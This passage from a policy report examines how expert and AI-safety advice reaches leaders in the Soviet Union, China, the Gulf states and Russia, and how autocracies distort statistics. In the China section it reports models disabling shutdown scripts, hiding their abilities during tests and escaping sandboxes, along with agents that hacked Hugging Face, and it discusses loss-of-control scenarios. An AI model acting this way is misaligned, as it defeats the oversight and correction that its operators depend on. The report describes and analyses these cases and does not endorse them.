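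Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms agreement with Washington, and they may have concluded that their missile defences would never work, in which case they would lose almost nothing by giving them up. Rani thinks it about equally likely that the leaders had lost faith in the technology and that they still had hopes for it. The scientists' argument would have been crucial only in the second case. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista 2023), however, quotes a 1972 assessment in which Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with the missile treaty and five other agreements. But he was writing to the Academy's leadership about work in which he had played a large part.

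The evidence from the 1980s is more direct, although much of it comes from people who took part. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes how Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist, accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984. Gorbachev became Soviet leader three months later, and Velikhov became one of his close advisers. In August 1985, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the Americans to do the same.

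Things could then move quickly. At a Moscow workshop in May 1986, Thomas Cochran, of an American environmental group, proposed that Soviet and American scientists jointly run seismic stations near both countries' test sites. Velikhov sought government approval over the weekend and signed an agreement. By 9 July American seismologists were in Kazakhstan with their equipment. The US House of Representatives voted for limits on American testing that August, but supporters needed another six years to get enough votes in the Senate.

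Velikhov also advised on missile defence. One of the heads of the Soviet missile industry wanted to put interceptors in orbit, much as President Reagan proposed in 1983. Velikhov took part in official reviews that exposed the weaknesses of such ideas, and his colleague Roald Sagdeev led studies that recommended cheap countermeasures instead. The Soviet Union never built a full counterpart to Reagan's system, but the scientists did not win every argument. In 1987 it launched a mock-up of a laser battle station, which failed to reach orbit.

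Soviet scientists' influence was also easy to lose. Evangelista found that after 1989 they were freer to promote their policies but less effective in getting them adopted. In the old system, a scientist who had persuaded the leader needed to persuade few other people. As power spread to a parliament and new parties, Soviet scientists had to compete for attention, as American scientists always had. Their influence also depended on a few people. Artsimovich and Millionshchikov both died in 1973, and Velikhov's patron, Gorbachev, lost power in 1991.

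### Lysenko

An expert who is badly wrong can reach the leader by the same route. Trofim Lysenko was an agronomist who rejected genetics and claimed he could change the inherited traits of crops by the way he treated them. In 1931 the Soviet government demanded new crop varieties within a few years, although breeders usually needed ten or more. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, thought this impossible. Lysenko promised to do it in less than three years, and he seems to have believed he could, unlike some Gulf advisers who later accepted timetables they didn't believe in.

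Police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told the Soviet agricultural academy that the party's Central Committee had approved his attack on genetics. Stalin had edited the speech. The historian Kirill Rossianov studied the draft and found that Stalin had cut some of the political language and mocked the claim that all science depends on social class. This suggests that Stalin believed Lysenko was right about plants and did not support him only for ideological reasons. After the speech, universities stopped teaching genetics and dismissed geneticists.

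Lysenko rarely ran the proper trials that would have exposed his poor results. He collected much of his evidence by sending questionnaires to collective farms, whose managers had every reason to report success. Failure would have been harder to hide in physics, because Stalin would have known the same day if the atomic bomb had failed. According to a well-known story, his officials planned a campaign against modern physics like the one against genetics, but dropped it in 1949 because the scientists building the bomb needed relativity and quantum mechanics.

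### Experts under one-party rule in China

China's nearest parallel involves Song Jian, a missile engineer and a much better scientist. He came across mathematical models of population on trips to Europe in the 1970s, and calculated that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that his figures and his standing as a defence scientist helped persuade the leadership to adopt the one-child policy in 1980, and that social scientists who warned about its effects on villages had less influence. Other scholars think the leaders had largely made up their minds already and used his figures to justify the policy.

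Advice now reaches Chinese leaders through a much larger system. According to On Think Tanks' *As the world turns authoritarian*, established regimes such as China, Vietnam and Saudi Arabia are comfortable with think tanks and give them a limited part in formal policymaking. Chinese institutes send short confidential reports up through ministries and party offices, and hope a leader will write a comment in the margin. Such a comment can start a policy change, and many institutes pay researchers a bonus for getting one. This gives researchers a reason to act as yes men, guessing what the leader already thinks and agreeing with it.

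Personal access to officials still matters. Zhu Xufeng, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, surveyed Chinese think tanks in the 2000s and found that those attached to the government relied heavily on their official links, while independent ones depended more on personal ties to officials. In a 2013 article, Zhu argued that experts' role also depends on how technical a policy is and whether the people who would lose from a change are part of the government. By that reasoning, an engineer advising on an obscure technical standard should find it easier to influence policy than one whose advice would end a project favoured by a powerful ministry.

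Depending on a patron for access has been as risky for experts in China as it was in Moscow. In 1985 reformers invited foreign economists on a Yangtze cruise to discuss how to move away from central planning. Zhao Ziyang, the premier, met them and took a close interest in their advice. Zhao fell from power in 1989 after opposing the use of force against the Tiananmen protests, and several of his advisers went to prison or into exile.

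Some experts have succeeded by going public instead. In 2003 a young migrant, Sun Zhigang, died in custody in Guangzhou after being detained for not carrying residence papers. Three legal scholars petitioned the national legislature to review the detention rules, and the government abolished the rules about a month later. One of the three, Xu Zhiyong, became a prominent dissident, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to fourteen years in prison.

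Under Xi Jinping the party has sought more expert advice while tolerating less debate. In 2015 it announced plans for 50 to 100 high-level think tanks, but it also made "improper discussion" of central policy a disciplinary offence for its members, who include many senior experts. It had already warned officials in a 2013 document against ideas such as constitutional democracy and a free press. Authorities in Beijing closed Unirule, an independent economics institute, in 2019. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had detained Zhu Hengpeng, a senior economist at a state academy, after he criticised Xi's handling of the economy in a private chat group.

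These restrictions apply mainly to politics and economic policy, so they leave technical experts more room. But the restrictions can widen, as they did for economists, who used to criticise policy quite openly. In 2023, Evangelista left open whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access that Soviet physicists had, and whether China's leaders could follow their scientists' advice if the security establishment objected.

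### What gets advice through

Experts need access to the person who decides, but even good access is not enough. The senior RAND adviser in Qatar met the emir's powerful wife regularly for ten years and still could not slow the school reforms. Sakharov had an even stronger claim to be heard, but when he objected to new nuclear tests in 1961, Khrushchev rebuked him in front of other scientists and officials, and the tests went ahead.

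Rulers are also more likely to take advice that helps them get something they already want. Brezhnev wanted an agreement with the Americans, and Stalin wanted bigger harvests. The Soviet change of mind on missile defence fits this pattern less well. At a summit in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, angrily defended anti-missile systems as a way of saving lives, and five years later his government signed a treaty restricting them. Soviet scientists may have changed the leaders' minds, but American officials were making the same argument, and the technology was also proving difficult.

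Experts speak more freely when they won't lose their jobs for giving bad news, which is why Jones's advisers were most useful in their first months. But being free to speak does not guarantee that rulers will listen, as Soviet scientists discovered after 1989. A government that protects its testers from punishment may therefore hear more warnings without acting on more of them.

Independent checking seems to have little effect on who gets a hearing, but more on how long a bad adviser lasts. Song got a hearing in 1980 even though nobody could then test a forecast for 2080. Lysenko lasted for decades partly because the people who reported on his methods depended on the state that promoted them. Members of the Academy of Sciences had more protection because they elected new members by secret ballot. In June 1964, after speeches by Sakharov and others, they rejected one of Lysenko's allies, which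 infuriated Khrushchev. Lysenko still kept his institute until a few months after Khrushchev lost power that October.

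## Who produces AI safety expertise in China, the Gulf and Russia, and whom does it reach?

Song Jian needed to convince one small group of leaders, and his standing as a weapons scientist gave him access to them. A Chinese scientist worried about AI today can approach many more people and institutions, but it is harder to tell which of them have influence. Several institutes test models, a network of experts speaks for China abroad, half a dozen ministries and agencies share responsibility for regulation, and a handful of party leaders make the decisions. The same few scientists appear in both the institutes and the expert network, but none of them is among the party leaders who decide.

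### Who tests

CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a think tank and testing body under the industry ministry. In 2024 it launched a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests, covering harmful content, resistance to attack and safety in particular applications. The results published in 2025 covered only invented answers and coding models. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to the benchmark, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new topics.

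Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed institute that also builds large models, so its staff know first-hand how such systems work. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing severe risks, written with Concordia AI, and tested 18 models against it for risks such as cyberattack skills, help with biological weapons and self-replication. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the testers used software written by the UK's AI Security Institute. This suggests that Chinese and Western methods are fairly close.

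In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, notes from Shanghai's yearly World AI Conference by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), Paul Triolo calls the laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China. But it competes with the companies whose models it might have to judge, and Triolo found little public evidence that it can make Alibaba or DeepSeek hand over a model before release.

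Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which does for the city roughly what a national safety institute does for a country. His group has gone furthest in focusing on catastrophic and even existential risks. Triolo sees a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the testing infrastructure and Beijing works out which risks to test for.

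### Who speaks abroad

After Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in late 2023, several Chinese groups tried to become China's equivalent. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute before any existed. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs these events from dozens of interviews and several hundred Chinese documents and media reports.

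The contest had no single winner. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Chinese experts launched CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as a network of existing institutions. Its members include Tsinghua University, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on a US trade blacklist. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has been its main public voice.

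Singer and his co-authors could find no dedicated staff, research team or separate budget at the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in 2025. Its British counterpart had £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA used Tsinghua University's address and telephone number, and its website existed only in English. Its Chinese name reverses the order of the English one, putting development before safety.

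CnAISDA's link to the state was also vague at first. Fu wrote that it had government support. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, publicly confirmed this in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) on that summer's Shanghai conference. In June 2026 CnAISDA itself still tested no models, although several of its members did.

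A foreign government that takes a question to CnAISDA will reach people who understand the question and may know the right minister, but none of them can order a company to run a test.

### Who regulates, and who decides

That power lies mostly with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, data and AI. Companies that develop large language models have to pass a security assessment and register before they offer a service to the public. No American agency imposes a comparable requirement.

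However, the assessments were designed for content security, which Singer and colleagues describe as the early priority of Chinese AI policy. It means that AI output must not upset the information environment that the party manages. The 2023 rules on generative AI therefore require tests that mainly check for politically sensitive material. The head of the Cyberspace Administration, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official who agrees with a foreign official that AI safety is vital may be thinking about banned speech while the foreign official is thinking about pathogens.

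The industry ministry handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the police and state security ministries deal with cybercrime and espionage. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, works under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance and is the one place where testers have a formal part in writing the rules. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, with vice-chairs from CAICT, a police research institute and two security bodies. Most of what TC260 writes is voluntary but may still be important. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that academic debates have had little effect on policy lately, and that the Cyberspace Administration keeps its influence through TC260 instead of rushing out new binding rules.

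Above all of them are Xi Jinping and the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's seven top leaders. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) highlights two members besides Xi. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission that oversees the Cyberspace Administration. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, oversees economic planning and technology. According to the analysis, threat assessments from the Cyberspace Administration are likely to reach the top quickly, through Cai.

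If that is right, AI safety findings reach Xi fastest through an agency whose deepest experience is in censorship. Its officials would recognise forbidden political content at once. But they would first have to understand a finding that some model had become much better at designing viruses, and they have had little reason to learn what such a finding means.

### The expertise–authority gap

The same Asia Society analysis, published in June 2026, calls this problem an expertise–authority gap, in which the people who can test AI models lack the power to act on the results and the people with that power can't test the models. The analysis finds one such gap in China and another in the United States.

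It divides the work of governing frontier models into five functions: technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and political approval. Both governments have bodies for each function, but neither has a single body that combines all five or is clearly responsible for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

In the United States, the expertise is mainly in CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. Five leading companies voluntarily let it test their advanced models, but it cannot block a release. It is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while they carried out a new executive order. The pause was either short or incomplete, since CAISI's joint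 assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July. The order created a classified test of models' hacking ability and asked developers to voluntarily provide up to 30 days' access before release.

In the United States, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons specialists have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024 to see whether the models help people build nuclear or radiological weapons. Chinese technical institutes do not appear to have built similar ties with their country's cyber and biological security experts, or to work as closely inside the companies as CAISI does. Chinese testers may therefore have nobody to ask whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous.

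| Function | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Tests models | CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | CAISI; Energy Department laboratories |
| Speaks abroad | Foreign Ministry; CnAISDA among experts | Treasury and State Department |
| Can stop a public release | Cyberspace Administration, mainly on grounds of content | No agency with a clear general power |
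| Decides | Xi and the Standing Committee | The president |

Diplomats and White House staff led the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington. Asia Society says this was because the delegations had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models. The change of president is a simpler explanation, and Asia Society itself accepts that mistrust and rivalry are still fundamental. But the makeup of the delegations may explain why the talks left so little work for a new administration to continue.

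The gap also makes false reassurance more likely, even in a state where nobody lies. An institute might test a model honestly, find a problem and publish a paper on it, but the ministry approving the product might never connect the two. From abroad this would look much like concealment, but it would need a different remedy, because protecting the testers from punishment does nothing if they have no one to report to.

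### How an idea about losing control moved upwards

It is rarely possible to trace how advice moves through the Chinese system, but the path of one idea, loss of control, is unusually well documented. Loss of control is the possibility that an advanced AI system will act on its own in ways that people can no longer stop.

A few Chinese scientists began to worry in the late 2010s that AI could threaten humanity. In 2021 an advisory committee chaired by Xue Lan wrote a set of ethical norms which included the principle that AI should always stay under human control. Zeng Yi and others signed an international statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At the Shanghai conference in July 2024, Yao said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated".

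Two months later, in September 2024, the idea appeared in an official document, TC260's first *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which lists AI risks and suggested remedies. The framework says nobody can rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, calls this the first explicit scenario of its kind in a Chinese framework.

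In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials, held a study session on AI. The official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Zheng Nanning, an expert in engineering and former university president, briefed them. He had not spoken publicly about the dangers of frontier AI at that point, but in July he told the Shanghai conference that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control".

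The second version of the framework followed in September 2025. It now described a sudden leap in intelligence before the AI started to acquire resources. It also made preventing loss of control a governing principle and introduced a system for grading risks, but it was no more binding than the first version. Carnegie Endowment (2025) treated it as a sign of how China's AI policy community was thinking, and possibly a preview of future standards.

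By July 2026 the idea had reached Xi, who told the Shanghai conference that AI should always remain under human control. On 14 September TC260 published the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it had prepared with research bodies and companies under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. The wording is close to Zheng's. The framework also says that testers have already seen models disable a shutdown script, hide their abilities when they noticed a test, or break out of an isolated environment into real systems. The same document calls promoting innovation the "first priority".

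The latest step came on 16 November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the party's journal of theory, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance") under the byline 青原 (Qing Yuan) (2026). The essay said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It also said that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differed from what humans expected, and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

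### Did the scientists do it?

The scientists may have persuaded the party. The order of events is consistent with this, and some of them have had access to senior officials, since Zheng briefed the Politburo and Xue advises the cabinet. Singer and colleagues, writing after the 2025 study session, thought the CnAISDA group might be influencing the leadership, although they also called its views a minority position in Chinese AI policy.

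This account has the same weakness that Rani found in the story of the Soviet physicists and missile defence. Nobody outside knows what Zheng told the Politburo. His public warning came three months after the briefing. He may have given it in private first, come to the view later, or felt free to speak only once the leaders had spoken.

The documents are also not fully independent of each other. The preface to the 2026 framework opens with a long sentence about AI's "unprecedentedly active period" that matches, word for word, a passage from Xi's speech quoted in *Qiushi*. The three systems named in the Politburo summary (monitoring, warning and emergency response) reappear in the framework's principle on loss of control. By 2026, experts were therefore taking some of their language from Xi, so agreement with him in TC260's framework and the party's journal isn't separate evidence that either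 reached the conclusion independently. The 2024 framework is better evidence that experts influenced leaders, because it came out before the leaders had said anything so specific in public.

Events offer another explanation. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Within days the *Qiushi* website published a commentary on the incident by Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"). It largely blames the United States for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety. It cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prizewinner from Canada, and Elon Musk to show that experts take the danger seriously, and the French researcher Yann LeCun as the sceptic, but mentions no Chinese scientists.

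That does not settle the matter either. The commentary quotes a remark Hinton made at the Shanghai conference in 2025. On the same trip, he met Shanghai's party secretary, a Politburo member, with Yao present. Chinese scientists may have had more influence by introducing foreign colleagues to officials than through anything they wrote, much as Soviet physicists drew authority from their contacts at Pugwash. The leaders may also have found the topic useful. Talking about human control lets China appear responsible while its rival's agents are breaking into other people's servers, and Singer and colleagues suspected from the start that Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly to be represented in global discussions.

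The party has been willing to do much less about the risk than its language suggests. The *Qiushi* essay gives a few lines to human extinction and far more to the gap between rich and poor countries and to American export controls. A follow-up on the journal's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), repeats that AI must stay under human control and proposes that countries begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It does not call for slowing AI development. According to jacquesthibs, some readers take the original essay as the journal's own view, not a change of policy.

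Working documents also lag behind the speeches. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, TC260's guidelines on emergency response, issued a week after the second framework, do not explicitly deal with frontier risks. Its 90-page report on AI agents is mostly about leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and chains of failures. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. The framework is still only guidance, though a law professor interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) said that regulators can judge companies against it. Policy on agents has moved further. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and said that users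 should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

An idea that a few academics held in the late 2010s had reached the party's leading journal by 2026. This is reasonable evidence that general warnings about AI, including alarming ones, can reach Chinese leaders. It is much weaker evidence that specific bad news can, because Yao's warning blamed nobody and endangered no one's promotion. A report that DeepSeek's next model had failed a safety test on biological weapons would embarrass a national champion that is now partly state-owned, along with any officials who had vouched for it. There is no public record of a finding like that reaching senior leaders.

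### The view from Shanghai

The best evidence against taking the official language at face value also comes from the July 2026 conference where Xi spoke. Alvin Graylin, who attended for the Asia Society, found that leading Chinese laboratories treat safety as a matter of complying with rules and seldom as a research goal of their own. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety", in practice, meant security and control of information. Biological and chemical misuse received comparatively little attention, and loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Graylin concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win Beijing's support, and that joint work against hackers and would-be poisoners had better prospects.

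Triolo, who went to the same conference, thought Xi's remarks on safety were groundbreaking, and heard a leading safety researcher joke that they "could have been written by me". Triolo now thinks China is spreading the work of a safety institute over a network, as it does in other strategic technologies, so foreigners were asking the wrong question a year earlier when they asked where China's institute was.

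The two accounts conflict less than they seem, since Triolo spent much of his time with the people who evaluate models and Graylin was describing the people who build and regulate them. Both can be right if China has a capable safety community that the companies can mostly ignore. But neither account is neutral evidence. Some of the people Graylin spoke to argued that American chip controls make AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power cut back on testing. This may be true, but companies that want more chips have a reason to say it. Researchers at a safety panel also have reasons to tell a visitor that their field is flourishing.

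Graylin's forecast already looks too pessimistic about official language, since the third framework appeared two months later and the *Qiushi* essay two months after that. His observation about the laboratories is harder to dismiss, because neither document requires companies to test for loss of control. CAICT's early 2026 results show the effect of the older priorities. Agents seldom produced harmful content, which regulators had checked for, but often failed to refuse harmful tasks.

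China's content regime could still become useful for safety testing, because the country already has an agency that can keep a model off its market, a registration process, and companies that are used to both. If the leadership wanted tests for dangerous abilities, it could add them to the existing assessment without creating a new authority, whereas US policymakers would first have to argue about whether any agency should have such a power. But the Chinese rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so they would miss a model that a company used only inside its own laboratory.

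### The Gulf

In the Emirates, an AI company can be very close to the ruler. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chairs G42, the main Emirati AI company, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. A warning could reach him without passing through a ministry, and he would be able to act on it.

G42 published a frontier safety framework in February 2025, after joining the same international pledge as the leading American developers. The framework covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, and requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. A board of the company's own executives oversees it. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi that makes the Falcon models, signed the pledge too. Researchers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, have built public sets of questions for checking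 whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests.

Saudi Arabia has concentrated authority in a similar way. Its Data and AI Authority, founded in 2019, writes ethics principles and answers to the prime minister, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. He also chairs Humain, the state-owned company that builds data centres and Arabic-language models, so the agency would take any warning about Humain's products to the company's own chairman.

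This arrangement closes the expertise–authority gap on paper, but it brings back the older problem of having to tell a powerful patron that his project has gone wrong. Many of the specialists in these institutions are foreigners on work visas, like the advisers Jones interviewed, and may be as easy to silence. Engineers may behave differently from education consultants, though, because a failed test is harder to soften in a presentation than a doubtful timetable. We cannot tell from a published framework whether G42's staff would take a failed test to Sheikh Tahnoon, or what he would do with it. That evidence would have to come from the people involved, as it did in Jones's study.

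### Russia

Russian companies adopted written AI principles earlier than most. In 2021 a group that included Sber, a state-controlled bank, and Yandex, the country's main search company, signed a voluntary code of AI ethics, and in 2024 the industry added a declaration on generative AI. Both are broad statements about responsible development, and neither sets thresholds at which a company would stop. G42's framework at least tries to set them.

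The technical work is closer to traditional computer security. The Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, runs a centre for "trusted" AI that studies attacks on models, tampered training data and flaws in the software that models run on. An agreement on securing model weights would need this expertise, but finding out whether a model will deceive its testers requires different knowledge.

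Sber has good access to the Kremlin. It builds one of Russia's main language models and hosts a yearly AI conference where Putin regularly speaks. But a company promoting its products to the president is poorly placed to give him bad news about them. His public speeches are also little evidence of what he hears in private.

Russia has also been further from the international discussion than China or the Gulf states. China, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates signed the declaration on AI risks at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, but Russia did not. Its closest official partner on AI is probably China. The Russian and Chinese premiers agreed in August 2024 to set up a working group on AI ethics, governance and industry, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. In July 2026 Russia was among the 29 founding signatories of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai.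 Russian officials could learn a good deal from Chinese testers through these channels. Outsiders can't tell from codes and communiqués whether an engineer at Sber who found a dangerous ability in a model would have anywhere safe to report it.

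## How much do nondemocratic governments distort their own statistics?

Nobody outside a government knows what share of failed AI tests it suppresses. But economists have estimated how far official figures on economic growth, air pollution and deaths at work depart from the truth, usually by comparing them with data officials don't control, such as satellite images or tax receipts. Most of these studies can't show whether a country's leaders were responsible for the distortion or were misled by it.

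### Growth figures and night lights

Countries tend to give off more light at night as they get richer. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used satellite records of this light to check official growth figures. The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Martinez found that the same increase in light came with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He did not assume that light measures output exactly.

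Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so a country that grew by 2 per cent would report 2.7 per cent. If it did this every year for twenty years, its economy would look about 15 per cent larger than it was.

The main weakness of checking growth figures against night lights is that some kinds of growth add less light than others. If autocracies tended toward these kinds of growth, their figures would look inflated even when accurate. Martinez found that the gap remained after he allowed for differences in economic structure and level of development. It was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints, which is hard to explain by lighting alone. *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, an earlier study, also used night lights to argue that authoritarian regimes overstate growth, but it has the same weakness.

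The 35 per cent is an average, so it may be badly wrong for any one country. It also takes democracies as the standard, but they exaggerate too, and their politicians can gain from it. Ho Fai Chan and co-authors used night lights to study democracies and found that overstating growth by about 1 per cent was associated with a 0.5 per cent increase in the share of voters who intended to support the government.

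### How Beijing corrects its provinces

In China, much of the exaggeration starts at the local level. Local statistical bureaus are formally part of the National Bureau of Statistics, but local governments fund them and decide whom to promote. NBER's *Official Statistics Overstate China's Growth Rate* notes that the national bureau recognises the problem but has no power over local governments. It instead calculates its own national total from the same surveys and records of land sales, vehicle registrations and foreign trade. Since the mid-2000s, the provinces' reported output has added up to about 5 per cent more than this national figure.

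Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, tested whether the correction was big enough by comparing official output with receipts from value-added tax, which a separate agency collects. The correction was about right until 2007 or 2008, but it did not keep up as local exaggeration grew after that. They estimated that growth from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points a year lower than the official rate. Since the official rate averaged a little under 8 per cent, this implies that growth was overstated by around 30 per cent, close to Martinez's average for autocracies.

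Tax receipts also depend on tax rules and on how well officials collect the money, and China reformed this tax more than once in the period. Chen and colleagues therefore also predicted output after 2008 from night lights, electricity use, rail freight, trade and national tax revenue. Their estimates again suggested that the official correction was too small. But this method assumes that output kept its earlier relationship to these indicators, while China was moving from heavy industry towards services, which need less electricity and freight. The gap between local and national totals isn't proof of lying either, since in the mid-1990s the provinces' figures added up to 4 to 6 per cent less than the national figure.

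Chinese leaders have probably long known that the local figures are unreliable. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then a provincial party secretary and later premier, reportedly told the American ambassador that such figures were "man-made" and that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. So the national overstatement after 2008 has at least two possible explanations, which tax data cannot distinguish. The statistics bureau may have been unable to keep up with more inventive local officials (internal distortion), or the leadership may have been content with a flattering total (external misreporting).

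### Numbers that decide careers

Local officials inflated only some statistics. Chen and colleagues found that after 2003 the whole gap between local and national output figures came from industry, and that local governments also greatly overstated investment. Local consumption figures, however, almost matched the national ones. Officials' careers depended on growth and investment, but not on household consumption.

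The political scientist Jeremy Wallace argues in *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts* (2022) that China's leaders limited their view to a few indicators, such as GDP, investment and fiscal revenue. According to New Books Network's summary of the book, they adopted this "limited, quantified vision" to survive the disasters of Mao's ideological rule. This approach gave local officials clear goals, but problems built up in areas the indicators didn't cover. According to Thornton's review of the book, Xi Jinping warned in 2013 against treating officials as heroes purely because of GDP growth.

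Officials are still tempted to cheat when better targets replace GDP. Chinese cities used to publish a daily air pollution index, and a day at or below 100 counted as a "blue sky day". *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* reports that to qualify for a national environmental award, a city needed blue skies on at least 80 per cent of days from 2003, and at least 85 per cent from 2007.

Without manipulation, days with a pollution score of 101 should be about as common as days with a score of 99. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2014) checked daily readings from Chinese cities between 2001 and 2010 for a sudden change in frequency at 100. They found one in about half of the cities' figures for PM10, airborne particles small enough to inhale. Suspicious readings were most common on days when manipulation was hardest to detect.

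In a follow-up, Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) estimated that between 4 and 16.8 per cent of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year were false. In a year with 280 such days, that would be 11 to 47 days. These tests only detect cheating around the blue-sky cutoff of 100. If a city had cut every reading by a fifth, its figures would have been far more misleading but would have shown no break at 100.

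Reported workplace deaths followed a similar pattern. Under a programme begun in 2004, each province received yearly ceilings for several kinds of accidental death, and officials who exceeded them hurt their chances of promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found that far fewer provinces reported tolls just above their ceilings than just below them. Better safety could explain a general fall in deaths, but it is unlikely to explain why so many tolls were just under the ceiling.

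Fisman and Wang had no independent count of deaths, so they could not say how many deaths officials had hidden. Some of the improvement may well have been real. Reported deaths fell further in provinces that also gave municipal officials incentives for safety, although those officials also had more reason to hide deaths. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman declined to call such incentives good or bad, and said people respond to them both by making workplaces safer and by manipulating the figures.

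### What happened when China automated its monitors

The best evidence on how to correct this kind of distortion comes from air pollution monitoring in China. City governments used to run the monitoring stations and report the readings, although their leaders' careers depended partly on the results. Then, as part of the "war on pollution" it launched in 2013, the central government introduced automated stations that sent readings directly to Beijing in real time.

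Cities automated their pollution monitoring on different dates. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used these dates to make 654 separate comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after automation. Weather or a holiday might make a city's air much worse in a particular week, but there is no reason for this to happen repeatedly on the day a city connects its new monitors.

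Reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent immediately after cities switched to automated readings, and it stayed higher. Satellite measurements of haze showed no matching jump, so the rise came from the change in reporting. If the automated readings were correct, cities had previously reported only about 74 per cent of the PM10 in the air.

Some of this 35 per cent increase may have come from the change of instruments, because new ones can give different readings from old ones even if both operators are honest. But the suspicious breaks at the blue-sky line are hard to explain by old equipment, and they make it more likely that deliberate manipulation accounts for a good part of the increase.

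The false figures had also harmed people who relied on them. Greenstone and colleagues found that online searches for face masks and air filters, which strongly predict purchases, increased after automation. Many residents had apparently been buying less protection than they would have wanted if they had known the true figures.

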